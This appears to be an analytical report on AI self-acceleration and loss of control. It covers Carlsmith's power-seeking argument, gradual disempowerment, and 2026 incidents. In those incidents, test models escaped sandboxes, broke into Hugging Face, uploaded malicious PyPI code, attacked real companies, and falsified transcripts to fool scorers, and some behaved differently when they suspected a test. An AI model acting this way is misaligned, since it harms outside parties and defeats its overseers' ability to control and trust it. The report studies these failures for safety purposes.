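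Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' chosen solutions for original ideas and found no component that wasn't already in the research literature. The human experts produced none either, so this doesn't show that the models were behind, though progress might slow if further gains depend on new ideas. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half. This matters because real research rarely comes with a clear score. TasteVal also doesn't test how well models choose which problems to work on.

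Adding the TasteVal trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model makes a self-sustaining loop look much more likely, but only in a fully automated laboratory. One important unknown is how valuable a smarter AI researcher is compared with more copies of the old one. In a fully automated laboratory, the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range for that value. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and if experiments also took more than about 30% of spending, it would not sustain itself at all.

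### AI 2027 and later forecasts

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a loop month by month. A fictional company uses AI to speed up its research, automates coding and then research during 2027, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. It was a scenario rather than a central forecast, and Kokotajlo's median date was 2028.

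In the scenario, AI triples the speed of algorithmic progress in January 2027. Cotra reasons that if overall progress is twice as fast, algorithms are already improving about two and a half to three times as fast, which is why Mowshowitz puts METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario. Other comparisons put reality behind the scenario. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues checked their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the predicted pace. Naam compared the scenario with tasks at OpenAI and Google and put it much further ahead of reality.

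Cunningham and colleagues raise a possibility that fits this mixed record. AI progress may accelerate first on work that a computer can check, including much of AI research, and much less on messier work. If AI sped up its own development this way, it could become extremely good at mathematics and programming but remain unreliable at many ordinary jobs.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since built a mathematical model of the process. With the values Kokotajlo preferred in August 2026, the model's median date for superintelligence was mid-2030, with a 46% chance that it would arrive before 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn then used the rate from TasteVal instead of his estimate of how quickly research judgment improves, which moved the median to late 2028 and raised the chance to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and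 that the skills TasteVal doesn't measure improve just as fast.

Cotra considers METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would require AI's contribution to research to keep growing faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. METR's public data cover only one year of faster progress, which is too short to distinguish compounding growth from a large one-time boost.

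## What loss of control means and how it could happen

Even if AI kept speeding up its own development, people might keep the resulting systems under control. Judging whether they would requires a clear definition of loss of control. The main definitions differ on how severe and lasting an event must be to count, so loss of control has already happened by some of them but not others.

### Three definitions

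The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs, defines loss of control narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition referred instead to "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, pointed out that this left it unclear whether a very difficult but successful recovery would count. The new wording includes such cases. This matters because, as Gruetzemacher (2026) explains in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, governments need plans for containing the AI if recovery is possible, but can only rely on prevention if it is not.

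The European Union's definition is broader. Its voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss need not be permanent or do great harm to count. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess this risk and three others: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code, the experts who led the drafting assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

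Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control instead of a single definition. A Deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. They set its upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on the level at which the US government treats a cyberattack on data as a national event. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and has the most severe outcomes possible, such as human extinction.

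One review of 130 works found 40 scenarios that involved loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and even the lowest was about 20 times the limit for a Deviation.

Stix and colleagues wanted to grade scenarios by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop. They had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both. Their chart therefore doesn't show the difference between a terrible but brief disaster and a milder one that never ends. If people lived comfortably but had permanently lost any say in how the world was run, there might be no economic damage to estimate. Stix and colleagues exclude this kind of disempowerment as too uncertain.

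The table applies the three approaches to some examples.

| Case | EU code | Safety Report, 2026 | Apollo's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model cheats on a test | Arguably | No | Deviation |
| A coding agent wipes a company's database after being told to change nothing | Arguably | No | Deviation |
| Stopping an AI means shutting down much of the internet | Yes | Yes | Bounded |
| An AI wipes out humanity | Yes | Yes | Strict |
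| People depend on AI so heavily that they can't take decisions back | Unclear | "Passive" loss of control, which it mostly leaves aside | Not graded |

The first two have already happened, so someone using the EU's definition can argue that loss of control has already occurred. Someone using the Safety Report's definition can accept the same facts and disagree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes the last case, defining loss of control to cover people passively ceding control as well as AI systems actively undermining it.

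### Misuse, accidents and software failures

If a terrorist uses AI to plan an attack, that is misuse, because the AI is doing what a person wants. Misuse is harder to separate from loss of control when the person wants the AI to escape human control. The Safety Report suggests that someone might direct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, a belief that people should have less control over AI, or attachment to the AI. The Singapore Consensus also includes deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous systems among the ways control could be lost. Such an event begins as misuse and becomes loss of control once nobody, including the person who released the AI, can stop the system.

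Many accidents are also correctable. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, distinguishes loss of control from single unauthorised acts in controlled tests. Two security incidents in July 2026 are harder to classify. One involved the UK AI Security Institute, and the other OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls both "loss of control incidents". This fits its definition, which requires only that operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override an AI's objectives. Under the Safety Report's definition, they were serious warnings but not loss of control, because they ended with published incident reports rather than with systems that nobody could stop.

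Ordinary software can fail disastrously too, but it doesn't resist repair. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an AI that runs a power grid for two towns. A flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. The result could be very harmful, but engineers can switch the system off and fix it. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or tried to stop the engineers from removing it.

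A failure can be extremely hard to stop even if no AI resists. Gruetzemacher describes many AI systems competing for energy or money so quickly that they exhaust critical supplies before people can intervene. He calls this accidental loss of control and distinguishes it from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, may be enough to stop runaway competition, but an adversarial AI may adapt to them.

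### Carlsmith's argument for a takeover

In the sudden pathway, a misaligned AI gains resources and resists correction until people can no longer stop it. Carlsmith divides the argument for this outcome into six premises about the period up to 2070. The premises concern systems that make plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. The table gives the probability he assigned to each premise in 2021, given that the earlier ones are true.

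| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
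| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable. Using low values for every premise gave him about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%. Multiplying many probabilities can also make a conclusion look less likely than it is, for example if people are reluctant to put any single premise close to 100%. Carlsmith thinks he may also be biased towards higher figures, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

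The third premise is about why an AI's aims might be wrong. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and the model may learn something slightly different from what they intended. The Safety Report describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still navigate well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location because it had learned the wrong goal.

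Carlsmith gives this premise only a 40% probability. He expects it to be very hard to build a planning system that would never seek power, whatever the situation, but a system has to behave well only in the situations it actually meets, and developers have some control over those. They can also penalise power-seeking in training and limit what the system can do.

If a misaligned system sought power, it could break into computers, make backup copies of itself, earn or steal money, and pay, persuade or threaten people into helping it. It might also behave well for a long time after release, until the chance of success outweighed the risk of being caught.

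An AI that does $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still a long way from disempowering humanity. He expects smaller failures to come first, and they could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Societies have held back from technologies before, as when nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors. These responses could fail if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from their mistakes, or if safer systems cost so much more that cautious companies lose to reckless ones.

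### Why many goals would make power useful

An AI could seek power as a means to another goal, without valuing power for its own sake. Carlsmith argues that almost any goal would be easier for a planning system to achieve if it kept running, stopped people from changing its goal, became more capable, and obtained better technology and more resources. This is called instrumental convergence because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

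Power can be thought of as the number of options an AI has. Suppose an AI is equally likely to want any one of ten outcomes, and it can either keep all ten within reach or let people restrict it to three. For seven of the ten possible goals, accepting the restriction guarantees failure. The restriction makes no difference for the other three, so resisting is never worse and usually better, provided that it has no downside of its own.

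In an OpenAI experiment that Carlsmith describes, two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them, yet both learned to take control of the objects. For example, the hiders blocked doorways and locked away a ramp before the seekers could use it. The experiment shows that AIs can learn to control resources while pursuing another goal. It does not show that advanced AI will seize power from people, because these were simple systems and taking objects broke no rules.

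One objection is that plenty of intelligent people have no interest in power. Carlsmith replies that for most people, seeking power isn't worth the effort. Few try to start a billion-dollar company, but almost anyone would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. For an AI with far greater abilities, gaining power might often take as little effort as picking up the cheque.

Another objection is that people seek power because evolution selected for it, and AI has a different history. This doesn't answer the point about options, which applies to any planner. But it suggests that developers might avoid the problem by training against power-seeking, which evolution never did. An AI could then have flawed goals and not consider seizing power as a way to achieve them. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but delicate, because the system would have to keep ignoring plans it could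 see would work. He considers instrumental convergence one of the parts of his argument most likely to mislead, since real systems may not plan as consistently as the theory assumes.

### How people could give control away

In the gradual pathway, people lose control without any AI rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems need people to function. If AI replaced people as workers, officials, soldiers and creators, these systems would no longer depend on people, and people would lose much of their influence over them.

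In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, the money would flow mainly to whoever owned the AI, or to AI systems that made their own spending decisions. Companies that kept people in charge would be slower and more expensive, so competition would push them to hand over more decisions to AI. People might still grow richer for a time, while a growing share of the economy served purposes other than theirs. In the worst case, AI would outbid people for land and energy, and they would struggle to afford necessities.

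States depend on their citizens to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Governments with oil money need less tax from their citizens, who tend to have less say in how they are governed. But oil states still need human soldiers and officials, whereas a state with automated police and armed forces might not. The comparison therefore supports the claim that accountability weakens when governments stop relying on taxes, but it can't show what happens when they stop relying on people altogether.

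Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed the communities holding it usually died with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

Protecting people in one of these areas can weaken them in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would keep their spending power but depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion in favour of further automation. All of this could happen even if each AI did exactly what its user asked, so making individual systems obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

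Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include only the feedback that makes things worse. He thinks people would notice what was happening, organise and fight back, perhaps before the most powerful AI arrived, because they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A society that drifted into catastrophe without serious conflict would be historically unusual.

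Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, arguing that competition would displace those who held out and that states with advanced AI could predict and suppress protests. But such surveillance comes late in their account. Early on, people would still have votes, jobs they could refuse to do and money they could refuse to spend. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, and the outcome depends on whether people resist while they still have something to bargain with.

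### What each pathway requires

The Safety Report lists three conditions for active loss of control: the AI must have the necessary abilities, it must tend to use them against human control, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The gradual pathway has its own version of each.

| Condition | Sudden pathway | Gradual pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Long-term planning, deception, recognising tests, evading monitors, copying itself and surviving attempts to shut it down | Doing most work and making most decisions better or more cheaply than people |
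| Tendencies | Pursuing unintended aims and seeking power to achieve them | Doing what users ask is enough |
| Surroundings | Access to computers, money or critical systems, with oversight too weak to stop it | Competition that punishes anyone who keeps people in charge, and no effective collective response |

In the sudden pathway, an AI would have to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough and how much of it current models already have. The Safety Report finds that leading models are starting to reliably show situational awareness, such as recognising that they are being tested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers the evidence for situational awareness highly contested and finds stronger evidence for strategic deception.

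An AI's surroundings are what people can control most directly. An AI that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend giving each system only the access and permissions its task requires, which companies can do without first solving misalignment. This advice is harder to follow in the gradual pathway, because competition rewards companies for giving AI more authority.

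### Three leading statements of the danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for more than two decades, argues that catastrophe is the default outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that developers train AI without being able to specify what it will end up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligent AI would probably have similarly unexpected wants, and fulfilling them would take resources that people need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people would lose the resulting conflict and get no second attempt, because safety methods that worked on weaker systems could fail on the first one able to win.

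MIRI and Carlsmith describe much the same mechanism but differ greatly in their confidence. Carlsmith puts the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, but it would be 52% if the last four of his six premises were certain. The tenfold difference comes almost entirely from his estimates of how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and whether people can correct the failures. MIRI's claim that there will be only one real attempt is therefore crucial. The claim is plausible if a system hides its aims until it can win, but less so if weaker systems fail visibly first, as Carlsmith expects.

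In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues argue that the danger comes from giving AI agency. They think training AI to imitate people and to maximise rewards could produce systems that deceive people and protect themselves. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions with probabilities but have no goals of its own. It could speed up research and judge whether an AI agent's planned actions were too dangerous to allow. The Safety Report includes this kind of non-agentic AI among the research directions that might help.

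The proposal is to build AI that has no reason to seek power, rather than to control AI that does. But customers want AI that can act for them, which is why Carlsmith puts an 80% chance on there being strong incentives to build systems that plan. A safe alternative would reduce the danger only if companies used it instead of agents, or if it could supervise agents more capable than itself.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is less certain of disaster in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He rejects the claim that training inevitably produces an AI that seeks power, because he thinks its proponents mistake a loose argument about incentives for proof. In his experience, models are more psychologically complex than single-minded planners and pick up many humanlike traits from their training text. But training is unpredictable, and he thinks some of the strange behaviour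 it produces could be coherent and persistent enough to be catastrophic in a very capable system. For example, a model might imitate the AI rebellions of science fiction or decide that a moral principle justifies killing people.

Amodei's argument assumes less than MIRI's, because it requires only that some systems go wrong, in various ways. It also leaves more room for prevention. He favours training models to have a good character, examining their internal workings, monitoring them and requiring companies to disclose what they find. He runs a company that sells AI, which gives him a reason to believe these measures can work, but not a reason to exaggerate how unpredictable its products are.

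### Which arguments need exponential growth

None of these explanations of why control might fail depends on exponential growth. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, whenever that may be. Bengio uses METR's trend to argue that there is little time, but his case against agents would be the same without it. Amodei relies on the trend most, inferring from years of steady exponential progress that AI could surpass people at almost everything within a few years. If growth slowed, his warning would be less urgent, but his reasons for expecting some models to go wrong would still apply.

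Carlsmith's figures give a rough idea of how much the arrival date of advanced AI matters. Only his first premise is directly about timing. If it were certain instead of 65% likely, and nothing else changed, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. Rapid growth could raise it further by leaving less time to make systems safe and learn from early failures, which would affect his third, fourth and fifth premises. But he thinks correction could also fail if AI improved gradually.

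Kulveit and colleagues designed their argument to apply to gradual progress. Slower growth would give people more time to organise the resistance that Jedlička expects, but it could also make each transfer of authority seem too small to oppose. AI that improved by the same amount every year could still bring about this kind of loss of control if it eventually did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people.

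## Whether greater capability brings loss of control closer

The argument that growing capability leads to loss of control depends on its last two premises, that more capable AI is harder to control and that the means of control will not keep pace. In 2025, most of the evidence about these premises came from staged experiments. Since July 2026, companies and outside investigators have also published detailed accounts of AI agents breaking into real computer systems.

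### Why abler systems could be harder to control

A more capable model can do more harm when it behaves badly. A model that can't write working attack code does no damage if it tries to break into a company's servers, but a more capable one with the same tendencies might delete the company's database.

More capable models also take on work that is harder for people to check. A programmer can review ten lines of code in a minute, but reviewing a week's worth of work might take most of a day. People who delegate such work to save time will be tempted to skip the review.

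Tests may also become less informative. A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave well only during tests, and its developers would then trust it on misleading evidence.

People also use more capable models more often. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs will do so about 100 times in 10,000 runs and 10,000 times in a million. The rate of misbehavior has to fall as fast as use grows to keep the number of incidents constant.

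These are reasons why a given tendency to misbehave would matter more as models become more capable, but they don't show that the tendency itself grows with capability. It could shrink, because more capable models may better understand what people want and developers may get better at training models.

### Capability without power

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, presents the best-known argument that growing capability need not threaten control. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. In their view, AI may transform society, but people can stay in charge of it without drastic new policies.

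"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes capability from power, which is the ability to change things in the world. A model that can plan a company's budget has no power over the company until somebody connects it to the accounts and lets it spend money. If the paper is right, rising capability is weak evidence that loss of control is getting closer, because control depends on what people allow AI to do.

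They also expect people to hand over power to AI slowly. Narayanan describes the process in four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models, and companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Some people adopt the products early, and eventually society adapts to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and benchmarks measure only the models. Where mistakes can do serious damage, as in hospitals and banks, the later stages could take decades.

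Companies can use ordinary methods of control, such as limiting each system's access (which Stix and colleagues recommend), requiring a person to approve important actions, keeping records and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that an AI will have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gives it an important one.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published on Substack, objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, and that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. Electric motors replaced muscle power but left the thinking to people, including how to run the motors safely, whereas AI could take over that thinking as well.

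A more direct objection is that an AI might take power that people have not given it. Breaking into computers, for example, is a capability that provides access nobody granted. Good behaviour in minor jobs is also weak evidence of good behaviour in important ones if the AI can tell them apart.

The spread of autonomous agents in 2026 is evidence against slow adoption, at least among consumers. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's Dots can send email and make purchases through any accounts a user connects. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) already covers risks from agents in real online communities, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

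Reorganising a hospital around AI takes more than setting up accounts, so the later stages of adoption may still be slow. But an agent needs only a password and permission to act, and millions of people can grant those within weeks. How agents are deployed therefore matters more, because many people, most of them not security experts, now decide what an agent may do.

### The break-ins of July 2026

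On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. It had also cut off their internet access, except to a server from which they could install software. The models found an unknown flaw in that server's software, got online, and broke into Hugging Face's production database.

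OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700, at most a few per cent of all the agents, joined the attack. But over 90% of the 533 that were communicating while the attack was under way joined it.

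The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked in order to fool it. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about tricking the automatic scorer, not people.

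Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, later found a fourth from January, and published an assessment of all four in September. Its models had been doing hacking exercises in which they had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional target. The instructions wrongly said that the models had no internet access.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to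 end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it then broke into someone else's machine.

The four incidents comprised seven runs. Anthropic found the first six by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have got online, a rate of about one in 23,500. It then scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe. Most of those runs probably offered no opportunity to attack anyone, so a rate based on all 481 million would understate how often such incidents happen when there is an opportunity.

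The rate was far higher when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 that month with internet access deliberately switched on. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident but reports no real-world harm.

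Weaker models have misbehaved too. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

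A count of incidents can't by itself show whether the problem is growing. In May, METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reported. A larger number next year could be the result of worse-behaved models, more agents or more careful searching.

### How much the set-up mattered

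Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. It replayed parts of the transcripts with small changes to find out what would have stopped the models.

Opus 4.7 took action against the real company in about 69% of unchanged replays. Adding a record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate, at 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read information. A forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. When the instructions offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the internal research model gave up in every replay that started from the point where its first target went down.

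These changes to how people deploy a model are easy to make, and they worked, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Mythos 5 was harder to stop when Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the UK AISI attack with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person.

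They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to a summary of the model's earlier work, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The ban might have carried more weight in the user's instructions. Even so, a 12% failure rate after an explicit ban is far too high for a system that can break into other people's computers.

The Hugging Face attack is better evidence that capability itself can defeat control. OpenAI had restricted the network, and the models got through by finding an unknown flaw. A model too weak to find it would have stayed inside. But Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack, and used open-source AI models to help contain and investigate it.

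A more capable model may defeat some controls but not others. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the first three of its incidents. But one monitoring system missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat the targets as simulated.

### Misbehaviour rates across models

If misbehaviour simply rose with capability, the newest and strongest models would have the worst records. The table gives results from three simulated tests, with each company's models listed roughly from older to newer. The first is a hacking exercise with no solution within the permitted scope, in which Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action. The second is a coding task that a model can't finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. In the third, Järviniemi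 and colleagues used 100 hacking scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted sandbox escape | Malicious code sent to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
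| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 32% |

Mythos 5 has the highest rate in two columns and the second highest in the other. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of the Claude models Anthropic compared, but it never tried to leave its sandbox and almost never sent malicious code. The rate also dropped in a separate Anthropic test with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's report on the Mythos 5.2 release in November.

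The rates depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in a third of Anthropic's runs but sent malicious code in 0.3% of UK AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and the software that simulated the model's surroundings was designed to draw out bad behaviour. Comparing models within a column is therefore safer than treating any one percentage as a forecast.

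Cheating on tests shows no simple relationship with capability. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed tried to cheat some of the time, but that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less. In December the security company Gray Swan published results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

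The three OpenAI models in the table are the main exception. Their rate of sending malicious code rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as they became more capable. The models' written reasoning suggests one cause. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Most of the other models mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that holds back only because of practical obstacles will do more damage once it is capable enough to overcome them.

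Training seems to matter more than capability for whether a model attempts an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Anthropic built a simplified version of that attack, with flaws that were easy to exploit, so that it would test willingness and not skill. None of eight released Claude models carried it out. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat for reward carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. The two versions presumably have similar abilities, so the difference must come mostly from the variant's training.

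This undermines the idea that more capable models inevitably behave worse. However, it does not guarantee how the next model will behave, because Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, and its pre-release checks had not indicated a problem this serious.

### Models that suspect a test

Another possible explanation for the newer models' better results is that they recognise the tests. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that its alignment might be under test. Later Claude models, which attacked far less, suggested this much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

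Suspicion can also raise a model's attack rate, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may expect no one to get hurt. In 89% of UK AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, whereas the near-zero rates for later Claude models may understate how often they would.

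Mythos 5.2 is especially hard to judge. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports on Anthropic's own audit, in which tools that examine a model's internal workings indicated in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%.

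A rough calculation shows how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could lower its measured rate of misbehavior. If Mythos 5.2 never misbehaved when it suspected a test, and it suspected one in 43% of the weakened-sandbox scenarios, then its measured rate of 3.1% would come entirely from the other 57%, and its rate in those scenarios would be 5.4%. If it had suspected a test in 96% of scenarios, its rate in the rest would be 78%. The 78% figure is almost certainly much too high, because a model can consider that it is in a test without behaving differently. But the published results don't rule out a true rate well above 3.1%.

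Researchers could narrow the range by measuring how a model's behaviour changes as the signs that it is being tested get stronger or weaker. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of this effect for Mythos 5.2.

### What studies of scheming got wrong

Scheming is when an AI secretly and strategically pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers reported that a chimpanzee named Washoe had signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

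Summerfield and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, argue that studies of scheming also rely too much on striking anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and falsely claimed to be blind. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the web on the model's behalf.

Many of the experiments also lacked a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They presented the result as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions.

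A study's scenario can make ordinary confusion look sinister. If researchers tell a model to finish its task no matter what and also to shut itself down, it may do either. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model similarly conflicting reasons to recommend two desserts. If its answers varied in the same way, nobody would call that a threat to humanity. They claim only that the studies couldn't establish whether models were scheming, not that scheming is impossible or unlikely.

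The 2026 investigations avoid several of these problems. They began with attacks on real systems, not invented stories about blackmail. They report how often each behaviour occurred and compare several models. The replays change one feature at a time, so Anthropic could show that Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked permission but not to signs that its target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues also checked whether Mythos 5 was just bad at weighing evidence. It gave more invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its invalid reasoning.

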